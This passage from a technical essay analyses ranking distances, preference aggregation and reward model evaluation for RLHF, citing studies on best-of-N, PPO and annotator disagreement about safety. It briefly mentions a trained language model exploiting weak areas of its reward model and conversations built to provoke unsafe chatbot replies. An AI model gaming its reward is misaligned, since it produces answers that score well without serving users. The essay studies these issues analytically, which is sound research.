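where p and q are the chances of drawing each of the two answers, and T is the chance of drawing something from place i or below. For five equally likely answers and three draws, the chances are 19%, 14%, 10% and 5% from top to bottom, in the proportions 4, 3, 2, 1. The order of the bottom two now matters a little, because all three draws may come from them. With five draws, the chances are 42%, 18%, 6% and 1%.

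Real models do not produce good and bad answers equally often. Suppose answers A to E are ranked from best to worst, and a model produces A, B and C 30% of the time each and D and E 5% each. If the best of three draws is shown, swapping A and B in the ranking changes the answer shown 38% of the time, while swapping D and E changes it less than 0.1% of the time. The right weights therefore depend on the model as well as on the number of draws, N, and they change during training.

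Exponential weights have a similar justification. In *The Unavailable Candidate Model*, Lu and Boutilier treat a consensus ranking as a fallback for when some candidates drop out after the vote. If each candidate is missing with probability p, independently of the others, the order of the candidates in places i and i + 1 matters when both are present and everyone above them is missing. This happens with probability p^(i−1)(1 − p)², so each weight is p times the one above it. Weights that fall by a third at each place, as in the example from Farnoud and colleagues, fit a system in which two thirds of the answers are unavailable. For a language model, an answer could be missing because sampling did not produce it or a safety filter blocked it.

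No mixture of menus penalizes a swap at the bottom more than one at the top. Some top-heavy penalties are also impossible. For example, a penalty of 1 for each of the top two swaps and 0 for those below would require a weight of 1 on menus of four and −2 on the full menu, but weights cannot be negative. Aveni and colleagues show how to convert any set of penalties into menu weights, so developers can check whether the penalties they have chosen correspond to any way of showing answers.

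### Majorities and divisive answers

The consensus ranking under a menu distance minimizes the expected number of annotators who would have picked a different answer from the one shown. It can favour an answer that most annotators put last.

Gilbert, Portoleau and Spanjaard (2019), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice*, illustrate this with an example from Baldiga and Green. Of 100 voters, 49 rank three options A, B, C, another 48 rank them C, B, A, and 3 rank them B, C, A. B beats A by 51 to 49 and C by 52 to 48, so the Kemeny ranking puts B first, although only three voters do. If each menu of two or three options counts equally, the consensus is A, B, C, with 201 disagreements, compared with 202 for C, B, A and 243 for the Kemeny ranking B, C, A. Drawing three answers independently, with each option equally likely, gives the menus the same equal weights. The system would then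 show A whenever it was available, although 51 of the 100 voters rank it last.

If the three options are jokes, that may be the right result, since 49 people get their favourite and nobody is much worse off. The same result is hard to defend if A gives an unsafe dose, but rankings alone don't distinguish the two cases.

Young and Levenglick showed that the Kemeny rule is the only one that meets three conditions. The example also violates one of these, that no option should rank directly above one that a majority prefers to it. Aveni and colleagues prove that every menu distance violates this condition if menus of more than two options have any weight. The other two conditions still hold if all answers have equal weight. The options' names don't affect the result, and two panels that reach the same ranking separately also reach it when pooled.

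Pooling works less well for the top answer alone. Two panels can both put A first but disagree about the rest, and the pooled ranking may then put another answer first. With equal answer weights, only a distance that counts just the full menu rules this out. Under that distance, the answer shown is the one with the most first places, so if A leads in both panels, it also leads in the total.

An answer that more than half of the annotators put first is always first in the consensus, whatever the menu weights. In the fever example, the six annotators who like A therefore outvote the five who think the dose is unsafe. If eight of the eleven objected and put B first, B would win, whereas the reverse major index kept A on top. If every annotator puts the same two answers in the last two places, the consensus does too, as long as menus of two have some weight and all answers have the same weight.

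### Weights on particular answers

Aveni and colleagues also let each answer have its own weight. When two rankings pick different answers from a menu, that menu adds the weights of both answers to the distance. The next table gives the petrol answer a weight of 10 and each of the others a weight of 1.

| Annotator's ranking | Menus of two | Menus of three | All five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B, A, C, D, E (top two swapped) | 2 | 6 | 2 |
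| A, B, C, E, D (bottom two swapped) | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| E, A, B, C, D (petrol first) | 44 | 66 | 11 |
| E, B, C, D, A (best and worst exchanged) | 50 | 72 | 11 |
| B, C, D, E, A (best moved to the bottom) | 17 | 12 | 2 |

With menus of two, a disagreement over the petrol adds a lot to the distance wherever it occurs in the ranking, even in the last two places. With larger menus, swapping the last two answers adds nothing, however much weight the petrol has, because neither answer would be shown. Developers who want the order of the lowest-ranked answers to count have to give small menus some weight.

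A high weight makes disagreement expensive, but it does not mark the answer as bad. It magnifies the votes of people who like the petrol as well as those of people who don't. In the full menu, the effect has an exact form. If f of m annotators put an answer with weight μ first, the total distance from a consensus that shows this answer is

(m − 2f) · μ + a constant

and the answer with the smallest total wins. Suppose five of eleven annotators put A first, four put B first and two put C first. With equal weights A wins, with 1 against 3 for B and 7 for C. If A has a weight above 3, B wins. But if six annotators put A first, m − 2f is −1, and a higher weight only helps A. The weight can stop a disputed answer from winning with less than half of the first places, but it can't overrule a majority.

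Weights on single answers also work badly when two answers are harmful, because they can penalise confusing the two more than confusing either with a safe answer. Suppose a suggestion to use a blowtorch replaced the refusal and also had a weight of 10. In a menu of two, a disagreement about whether petrol or a blowtorch is worse would add 20, while confusing either with a safe answer would add only 11. Kumar and Vassilvitskii multiply the weights instead of adding them, which gives 100 and 10. A separate penalty for each pair, like the penalties based on similarity, avoids this problem.

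The priority distance that Chen and Jagadish propose does too. They imagine ten admitted applicants, the top three of whom receive scholarships. Changing who is admitted has an infinite penalty, changing who gets a scholarship has a penalty of log 2, and reordering people within a group has no penalty. In the wasps' nest example, a developer could set a large penalty for any ranking that puts a harmful answer above a safe one, and the order of petrol and blowtorch would not matter. But the distance is the largest penalty that applies, not the sum, so one such mistake counts as much as six.

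All of these methods need someone to decide which answers are harmful, and that judgment doesn't come from the rankings. Nishimura and Ok give the relatively innocent example of a political analyst who assigns more weight to the two main presidential candidates, regardless of what voters think of them. Aveni and colleagues mention sponsored links, where the party merging the rankings has its own preferences. The weighting that protects users from petrol could also be used to favor an advertiser.

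The weights can also determine the consensus when the votes alone do not. Three annotators who rank A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B produce a cycle, and no rule that ignores names can choose among the answers. If C has the largest weight and only menus of two count, the consensus is B, C, A. This ranking respects both majorities that involve C and overrules the one that prefers A to B. C comes second, so giving this harmful answer extra weight does not put it last.

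### Finding the consensus

A computer can quickly find the distance between two rankings without listing the menus, but finding the consensus ranking is harder. Gilbert and colleagues prove that when all menus of up to k answers count, finding it is NP-hard for every fixed k of three or more, even with four voters. *Space reduction techniques for the $3$-wise Kemeny problem* (2023) looks for ways to shrink the search when k is three. As with the Kemeny ranking, this difficulty doesn't matter for five answers. If only the full menu counts, finding the consensus just requires counting first places.

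For longer lists, Aveni and colleagues replace the menu distance with a kind of footrule, which measures how far an answer has moved by the change in the number of menus from which it would be picked. The consensus under this footrule is quick to compute, and its total menu distance is at most twice the minimum, or 1.5 times if all menus have equal weight. Unequal answer weights multiply these bounds by the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, so a weight of 10 on the petrol raises 1.5 to 15.

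They also extend a method of Lu and Boutilier that works out the top of the ranking carefully and leaves the rest in arbitrary order. If all menus and all answers have equal weight, working out nine places at a time is enough to come within 10% of the minimum, however long the list. But their upper limit on the number of steps grows with the tenth power of the list's length, so the guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest. Leaving the rest of the ranking in arbitrary order is also a problem if it contains harmful answers.

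### Use in training

No known language model has been trained with a weighted Kendall or top-difference distance, although such work could exist under another name. The most similar methods are the losses based on the reverse major index and NDCG. *One Model for All* (2026) uses ordinary Kendall distance, but only for evaluation. Its method, MOC, trains one model that users can steer between two objectives. The paper uses Kendall's tau to test whether the outputs shift in the same order as the requested balance. Tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Weighting all pairs equally makes sense for this test because users may see outputs from any point on the scale.

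Developers could train on menus without computing a distance by asking annotators to pick the best answer from menus of the size the system will use. But fitting scores to those picks would not produce the menu distance's consensus. Suppose a multinomial logit can give each answer any score and annotators see every menu of k answers equally often. By the same argument as for Bradley-Terry, the fitted scores then order the answers by their total number of picks. An annotator picks the answer they rank i-th out of n from C(n − i, k − 1) menus, so with five answers and menus of three, the places are worth 6, 3, 1, 0 and 0 points. Menus of two give the Borda count's 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

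In the fever example, menus of three give B 48 points and A 36, and menus of four give B 26 and A 24. A comes first, by six points to five, only when annotators pick from all five answers at once. With smaller menus, the five annotators who object to the dose would keep A out of first place, but the menu distance, applied to the same eleven rankings, puts A first for every menu size.

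## Experiments on which ranking errors matter after training

The menu calculation implies that when a system shows the best of many answers, mistakes near the top of the ranking do the most damage. Researchers can test this by comparing a reward model's rankings with those of a stand-in for the truth, then checking how good the answers are when the reward model is used to select them or to train the language model. The most useful measure of ranking error is the one that best predicts the quality of those answers.

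### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on about 105,000 preference labels, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the truth, with the other nine as imperfect copies. The researchers used every reward model in two ways. One was best-of-N with 1,280 answers per prompt. The other was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the language model to earn higher rewards. They measured success by the share of the possible improvement that an imperfect copy achieves:

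(true score using the copy − starting score) / (true score using the truth − starting score)

If the true reward model would raise the score by 2 points and the copy raises it by 1.5, the share is 75%.

Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that a copy puts in the true order, had a rank correlation with success of 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. Picking the most accurate copy was still risky. On a scale where the best result scores 1, the second best ½, the third best ⅓ and so on, the most accurate copy averaged 0.63 under best-of-N and 0.52 under PPO. The PPO correlation is also unstable. In a separate comparison of penalties for straying from the starting model, the same no-penalty setting that had given 0.61 gave 0.48, and a moderate penalty gave 0.67.

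Wen and colleagues then sorted the answers to each prompt by true score and tested accuracy on different parts of the ranking. Success under PPO depended most on telling high-ranked answers from middling ones, while accuracy on middling and low-ranked answers better predicted success under best-of-N. They suggest this is because PPO optimizes harder, so more of its answers end up near the top.

I find that hard to reconcile with a choice among 1,280 answers, where only the answer the reward model ranks first matters. But a test can predict damage even if it doesn't include the errors that cause it. Flipped labels probably make a reward model worse throughout the ranking, and if the best answers are nearly tied, pairs far from the top may show the amount of noise more reliably.

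### Five answers per prompt

The same paper compares several measures on five answers per prompt. The Kendall correlation is then 1 − K/5 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − S/20, where K and S are the Kendall and squared Spearman distances. The best-of-5 measure uses only the copy's first choice and is the share of the possible improvement over an average answer which that choice achieves. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with success.

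| Measure | Best-of-N | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise accuracy, two answers per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Pairwise accuracy, five answers | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Best-of-5 | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| NDCG | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| ξ correlation | 0.677 | 0.688 |

The differences among the five-answer measures are too small to favour any of them. Without ties, the Kendall correlation equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so the two should predict success equally well. Their figures still differ by 0.009 and 0.015, which gives an idea of the noise in the table.

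The ξ correlation has the highest figures, but it would be a poor guide to preferences in general because a complete reversal gets the same score as perfect agreement. To calculate it, we list the answers in their true order and add up the sizes of the jumps between neighbours' places in the copy's ranking. These jumps are equally small in both cases, so both score 0.5 with five answers. The measure can work here only because none of the copies comes close to reversing the true order.

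Random label flips may also explain why measuring the first choice does no better than measuring the whole ranking. If noise damages every part of the ranking, any reasonable measure will detect it. Wen and colleagues also tested reward models trained on different portions of the data, and accuracy predicted their success less well than it did for models of different sizes trained on the same data.

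For a fixed number of comparisons, ranking more answers to fewer prompts improved the prediction under best-of-N, though the benefit soon levelled off when there were few comparisons. This change made little difference under PPO.

Rank correlation looks like a much better predictor in Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*. They treated one reward model as the truth and used five others to choose from 128 answers per prompt, on three data sets. Where a reward model's Spearman correlation with the truth was only 0.09, a random answer beat the chosen one 52.7% of the time. At a correlation of 0.75, a random answer won 0.8% of the time. Across all fifteen combinations of reward model and data set, the correlation between the Spearman figure and the random answer's win rate is −0.98. Prediction is easier here because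 the reward models ranged from useless to good. Among those with Spearman correlations between 0.33 and 0.39, a higher correlation goes with a lower win rate much less consistently.

### Why the top should matter more

There is a theoretical case for weighting the top in Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Chasing the Tail*, whose title refers to the best answers, not the worst. They measure an answer's quality by the share of the starting model's answers that it beats, and suppose that the reward model gives the right set of scores but may assign them to the wrong answers. Let q(u) be the true quality of the answers that the reward model places at level u, where 0 is the bottom and 1 the top. After training with penalty β, the average quality is

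∫ q(u) · exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The exponential gives the most weight to whatever the reward model places at the top. With β = 0.1, the formula gives these results:

| Error in the reward model's ranking | Pairs in the right order | Average quality after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 90.0% |
| Bottom half reversed | 75% | 89.8% |
| Top half reversed | 75% | 59.5% |
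| Best 1% and worst 1% exchanged | 96% | 80.6% |

Reversing the top half of a ranking and reversing the bottom half produce the same Kendall distance, but the first lowers quality by 30 points and the second by 0.2. Swapping the best and worst answers lowers quality by 9 points, although it leaves 96% of pairs in the right order. The effect of an error depends on where the reward model ranks an answer, not on where the answer belongs. Confusing two terrible answers is harmless by this measure as long as both stay near the bottom, but ranking one of them first lowers quality a lot.

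The experiments in *Chasing the Tail* support the theory less directly. GPT-4.1 wrote a grading checklist for each prompt and refined it by comparing two answers. On one set of general prompts, a language model trained on the resulting scores beat a fixed opponent 36.8% of the time when the compared answers came from a stronger model, and 33.5% when they came from a weaker one. On medical prompts, the rates were 26.5% and 22.4%. GPT-4.1 may have written better criteria because it saw the stronger model's answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking the best answers correctly. GPT-4.1 also judged the results.

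Two reward models with similar accuracy can also behave very differently as N grows. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers correct and wrong answers whose reward scores follow two normal distributions. If correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, best-of-N first improves and then gets worse, because the highest score increasingly belongs to a wrong answer. The turning point is roughly

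N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w their standard deviations. Suppose the averages differ by 1 and σ_c is 1. If σ_w is 1.25, the reward model orders 73% of mixed pairs correctly and the turning point is about 3,000 answers. If σ_w is 1.5, accuracy is still 71%, but the turning point is about 7.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) proves a more general result for answers that are either right or wrong. As N grows, the success of best-of-N depends only on how common right and wrong answers are among the very highest scores. If wrong answers dominate there, best-of-N approaches the worst outcome, even if right answers usually score higher.

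Reinforcement learning depends on how far apart a reward model's scores are, as well as on their order. A reward model that gives three answers scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 ranks them the same way as one that gives them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Best-of-N would choose the same answer with either, but training would progress more slowly with the first because its scores vary less. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, because of this effect, a more accurate reward model can raise the true reward much more slowly than a less accurate one. No ranking distance measures the spread of scores, which may be part of why rankings predict best-of-N results better than PPO results.

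### Public votes on the trained models

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested nine reward models against public opinion. They used each one to train a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, then put the nine versions on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Visitors cast 12,190 votes on these and three models without this training.

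The differences were modest. Judging by their scores, the best trained version would win about 56% of votes against the worst. Four of the nine versions scored slightly below the model they started from, though within the margin of error.

Of the measures based on human preferences, a reward model's pairwise accuracy on earlier Chatbot Arena votes best predicted the public's scores. Kendall and Spearman correlations had almost no predictive value, but they compared rankings of 20 chat models, not rankings of answers. Frick and colleagues ranked the chat models by how often a reward model preferred each one's answers, then compared that ranking with the public's.

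A reward model can rank models correctly even if it misjudges many of their answers. Suppose people prefer model X's answer to model Y's 60% of the time, and a reward model gets 30% of the comparisons wrong at random. It then prefers X's answer 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), so it still ranks X above Y. The result is therefore not evidence against using Kendall or squared Spearman distance on answers to one prompt.

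The training set-up also gave the lower places little influence. For each prompt, the reward model ranked 16 answers. Its first choice became the preferred answer, and the rejected answer came from a randomly drawn place in the ranking. On average, reordering the other 15 would have changed nothing. This suggests that a measure of the first choice would predict best. Frick and colleagues tried several such measures, using sets of up to 32 answers to maths, coding and other questions, but these measured whether the chosen answer was correct, which is only part of what visitors vote on.

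A reward model's accuracy in its weakest areas predicted the public's scores better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues measured accuracy separately for categories such as hard prompts, maths and coding. Accuracy near the low end of a model's range across categories reached a correlation of 0.80 with the public's scores. They suggest that the language model can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. This is plausible, but with only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.96. Frick and colleagues also tried many combinations of measure and category, which made it more likely that at least one would show a high correlation by chance.

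### RewardBench 2 and the limits of accuracy

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model scores one good answer and three bad ones, and succeeds only if the good one scores highest. This is a menu of four, so the order of the three bad answers doesn't count.

Malik and colleagues ran 113 reward models on the benchmark and also used them to choose from 16 answers on seven other tests. Average scores on the benchmark and on the other tests had a correlation of 0.87. This strongly supports measuring the first choice when a system uses best-of-N, although the study did not compare that measure with a ranking distance on the same answers.

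PPO results were less predictable. In 17 training runs, poor benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the language model being trained. Results were also worse when the prompts used for the reward model didn't match those used for PPO. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

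The benchmark also has 102 prompts with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. The model can therefore rank "red" and "green" in either order, but a strong preference for either lowers its score. This scoring rule handles near-ties better than the five ranking distances do. Scores on these prompts predicted results on the other tests less well, but none of those tests directly measures this ability.

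Accuracy also doesn't measure the reasons behind a choice. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write an explanation before they choose. Their accuracy only weakly predicted the quality of the language models they trained. A score that also checked the explanation, measured on HelpSteer3, had a correlation of 0.947 with that quality. In the fever example, one reward model might reject answer A because of its dose and another because of its length. Both would rank the answers identically, but only the first would be likely to reject another answer with an unsafe dose.

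### Training on groups that disagree

Most of these experiments compare a reward model with a single stand-in for the truth, so they measure error, not disagreement among people. Flipping labels at random imitates careless annotators, not five people who all object to the same dose. Chatbot Arena combines its visitors' conflicting votes into one score per model, which does not show whether a minority disliked the result. To compare distances fairly, researchers would have to train a separate model on the consensus that each distance produces from the same conflicting rankings, then ask both the majority and the minority to judge the answers.

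*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) comes closer to this by testing reward models on the preferences of individual users and comparing the results with best-of-16 and PPO. However, it measures how well a reward model predicts each user's preferences and doesn't address how to merge the preferences of users who disagree.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) used a ranking distance directly in training. They trained Gemma, a small language model, to rank the possible answers to questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys. Each country was treated as a group with its own target ranking, based on a prediction of how many of its people would choose each option. The model's reward depended on how well its ranking matched each country's.

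The study compared three rewards. The first was the Kendall correlation. The second, called Borda in the paper, gives points for each place that holds the right option. With four options, the places are worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so this reward is related to a weighted Hamming distance and is not the Borda count. The third was 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The table shows the rewards when a country's ranking is A, B, C, D.

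| Model's ranking | Kendall | Position-weighted | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B, A, C, D (top two swapped) | 0.67 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A, B, D, C (bottom two swapped) | 0.67 | 0.7 | 0 |
| D, B, C, A (best and worst exchanged) | −0.67 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, C, D, A (best moved to the bottom) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The position-weighted reward penalises swaps of neighbouring options more heavily near the top of the ranking. But it gives more credit to a ranking that exchanges the best and worst options than to one that swaps the top two, because the first error leaves the middle options in place.

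If the server averages the rewards over all countries, the three rewards have different targets. The Kendall reward is highest for the Kemeny ranking of the countries, and exact match is highest for the ranking that the most countries share. The position-weighted reward favours the ranking with the most weighted matches. Srewa and colleagues also tried the lowest reward, the highest reward, and an adaptive method that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly. With the adaptive method, the average scores were:

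| Training reward | Kendall score | Position-weighted score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (supervised training only) | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Kendall | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Position-weighted | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Exact match | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The Kendall and position-weighted rewards each produced the best score on their own measure, and training on Kendall correlation lowered the position-weighted score. The position-weighted reward produced more exact matches than the exact-match reward did (39% against 35%), possibly because the exact-match reward gives no credit for a nearly correct ranking. Under the position-weighted reward, the average position-weighted score rose from 0.50 to 0.61, but the worst-served country's score rose only from 0.41 to 0.45.

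The paper gives no margins of error for these scores. Its target rankings come from the share of people in a country who would choose each option, not from rankings that individuals gave. If 50% of a country would choose A, 30% B and 20% C, the country's ranking is A, B, C, even if everyone who chose A would put B last. The experiment therefore treats everyone in a country as holding the same ranking and covers only disagreement between countries.

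In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, by contrast, six rules for merging rankings all put five models in the same order. The researchers trained Llama models on the preferences of different groups, including a pool of 1,394 people and a panel of 145 drawn by lottery to resemble American adults. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five models' answers to each of 3,000 questions five times. The researchers merged these 15,000 rankings with the Borda count, the Copeland rule, the Kemeny rule, and the Bradley-Terry, Plackett-Luce and Mallows models. The panel's model came first and the untrained model last.

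This agreement is not surprising, because the majorities were consistent with the average places. Even the closest neighbours, at 52% to 48%, kept their order under every rule. The fitted Mallows model has a dispersion of about 0.80, which implies that a typical ranking differs from the consensus on about four of the ten pairs. But most of this variation was between questions, and two rankings of the answers to the same question differed on only about one pair in ten.

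The rules therefore averaged one AI judge's opinions over many questions and did not settle disputes between people about a single answer. They also played no part in training. The choice of people did affect the trained model, since the panel's model beat the full pool's 62% of the time.

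## Safety disagreements and the bottom of the ranking

Rules for merging rankings can put five models in the same order over thousands of questions and still rank one dangerous answer differently. Annotators disagree about such answers in two ways. They may agree that several answers are bad but order them differently, as in the wasps' nest example, where one annotator puts the refusal last and another puts the petrol answer last. Or some annotators may put an answer at the bottom while others put it at the top, as in the six-to-five split over the dose in fever answer A.

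A dispute over the order of bad answers changes how often users see each of them, while one over whether a popular answer is bad can change the answer most users see.

### How often users see the worst answer

A language model samples its answers, so even the lowest-ranked answer sometimes appears. Suppose five answers start out equally likely, each answer's reward is the negative of its rank, and β = 1. After standard training, each answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the one ranked just below it. The table compares the trained model with best-of-4, assuming a correct reward model and independent draws from the original model.

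| Place in the ranking | Shown when the trained model samples | Shown under best-of-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63.6% | 59.0% |
| 2 | 23.4% | 28.0% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 0.16% |

When the system samples its replies, an unsafe answer appears about 12,000 times in a million if it is ranked fifth and last, 32,000 times if fourth, and 636,000 times if first. A disagreement over whether the answer belongs first or last therefore changes the number of unsafe replies about thirty times as much as a disagreement over whether it belongs fourth or fifth.

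Under best-of-4, the worst answer appears only if all four draws produce it, which has a probability of (1/5)⁴, or 0.16%. If the reward model wrongly ranks it fourth instead of last, that probability rises to 2.4%. The increase in percentage points is slightly larger than in the sampling system, so choosing among four answers does not by itself make the order of the lowest-ranked answers unimportant.

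This happens because bad answers are as common as good ones in this example. Suppose instead that the original model produces each of the last two answers 5% of the time and each of the other three 30% of the time. Moving the unsafe answer from fifth to fourth place then adds 0.35 percentage points to its share when the system samples, but only 0.009 points under best-of-4. Drawing more answers also reduces the effect. With 16 draws from five equally likely answers, the system returns the fourth-place answer less than once in a million replies. Developers therefore have more reason to care about the order of the lowest-ranked answers if their system samples than if it picks the best of many answers.

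A smaller β also makes the lowest-ranked answers rarer. With β = 0.5, the last two answers in the sampling system appear in 0.2% and 0.03% of replies. But Halpern and colleagues warn that a weak penalty for diverging from the reference model can magnify errors that looked minor in the reward model. If an unsafe answer wrongly ranks first, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises its share of replies from 63.6% to 86.5%.

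If two equally dangerous answers, such as petrol and a blowtorch, hold the last two places, users of the sampling system see one of them in 4.3% of replies, regardless of which ranks lower. At the bottom of a ranking, order matters only between harmful answers and merely unhelpful ones.

### The missing threshold

A ranking shows which answers are better than others, but not whether any of them is acceptable. The worst of five answers about boiling an egg may be off by a minute, while the best of five detailed answers about making nerve gas at home is still dangerous. A distance that gives extra weight to last place does so in both rankings.

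Bradley-Terry training also lacks a cut-off for safety. It determines only the differences between rewards, so developers cannot treat a reward of zero as the line between safe and unsafe responses.

Ratings contain some of the information missing from rankings. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate up to four answers to each opening message on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Developers can turn ratings into a ranking but cannot recover ratings from one, because scores of 95, 90 and 85 produce the same ranking as scores of 15, 10 and 5. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that ratings are noisier than rankings and harder to compare between people. A low rating also doesn't show whether the answer was dangerous or only dull.

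Including a refusal among the answers gives a rough threshold. An annotator who ranks the petrol answer below the refusal would rather the user got no help than that advice. However, the second wasps' nest annotator ranked the refusal last, and a refusal can also do harm. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, note that people who ask a chatbot for help in a crisis may find a refusal invalidating and may miss information they need.

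A more direct method is to ask annotators whether each answer is safe. That gives a threshold for each annotator but no shared threshold.

### Who disagrees about harm

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" counted as judging the conversation unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters whose work looked careless and compared the majority's verdict with that of in-house safety experts.

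The experts and the majority disagreed on 34% of the conversations. The experts judged 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority judged them safe, and the reverse happened in 4%. A majority vote would have passed about 105 conversations that the experts considered unsafe. Some of this gap may reflect company policy more than danger, because the experts define the guidelines and the questions also cover topics such as endorsing brands.

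Experts also disagree among themselves. Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four language models gave to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used the same scoring guide, but their agreement on its eight criteria ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a common minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about attention deficit disorder. In interviews they described different clinical approaches, such as putting safety first or giving priority to keeping the person engaged. An average of their scores may not match any approach a psychiatrist would follow. Three raters are too few to establish how common each approach is.

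People agree more about extreme cases. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans rated the harmfulness of 150 requests from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and a request for help with child trafficking marked the top, so the ratings had fixed reference points that rankings lack. Ratings varied most for requests of moderate to fairly high harm. If answers follow the same pattern, annotators will seldom disagree about petrol on a wasps' nest and disagree more often about a doubtful dose.

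Features of the requests explained about 27% of the variation in harm ratings, and the raters' traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. The requests differed widely in harm by design, which limited how much the traits could explain. Men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ratings, and people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones.

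The pattern by education can reverse on a particular question. In an example from *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), college-educated annotators labelled a chatbot's suggestion of tea for a cough as unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less labelled it as safe. The paper does not claim that education caused the difference.

Safety judgments also vary with culture. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched more than a thousand records and found only eight safety data sets that reported both raters' demographics and their countries. In six of them, raters' cultural region helped predict their judgments beyond what standard demographics could predict. The researchers estimate that about 10% of the items would pass as safe if developers ignored culture, even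 though some cultural group considers them unsafe.

Some of the disagreement may be about who is at risk. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of generated images, annotators gave different ratings for harm to themselves and harm to others, and the size of the difference varied between demographic groups. An annotator who puts an answer last may have a more vulnerable reader in mind.

General preference data rarely capture this. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries, including comparisons on 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged. Each person picked the best of four answers, so the choices don't show which of the other three they considered harmful. Written explanations accompany 44% of the comparisons and may sometimes reveal this.

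### Training on the disagreement

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when developers discard safety disagreements before training. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to questions related to gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, but opinions also varied widely within each sex. About three people rated each answer on a five-point scale, and their ratings differed for 85% of the answers. The researchers then combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each result to train seven language models with DPO.

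| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
| --- | --- |
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

Using average ratings reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping every rating, and both reduced it more than using majority votes. This resembles the contrast between squared Spearman distance, which follows averages, and Kendall distance, which follows majorities, although the experiment used ratings, not rankings.

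The amount of data may explain part of the result. Requiring full agreement leaves only about 15% of the answers, and three people rating on a five-point scale may often not reach a majority. GPT-4o-mini judged the trained models' toxicity, so the experiment does not show whether the people who had objected were happier with the new answers.

### A separate limit on harm

Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, separates harm from helpfulness. Annotators compare answers on each criterion and also label every answer safe or unsafe. Developers train a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harm data. The labels teach the cost model to give unsafe answers a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost, which supplies the threshold that rankings lack. Training then maximizes

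average reward − λ · average cost

and raises λ whenever the average cost exceeds a limit.

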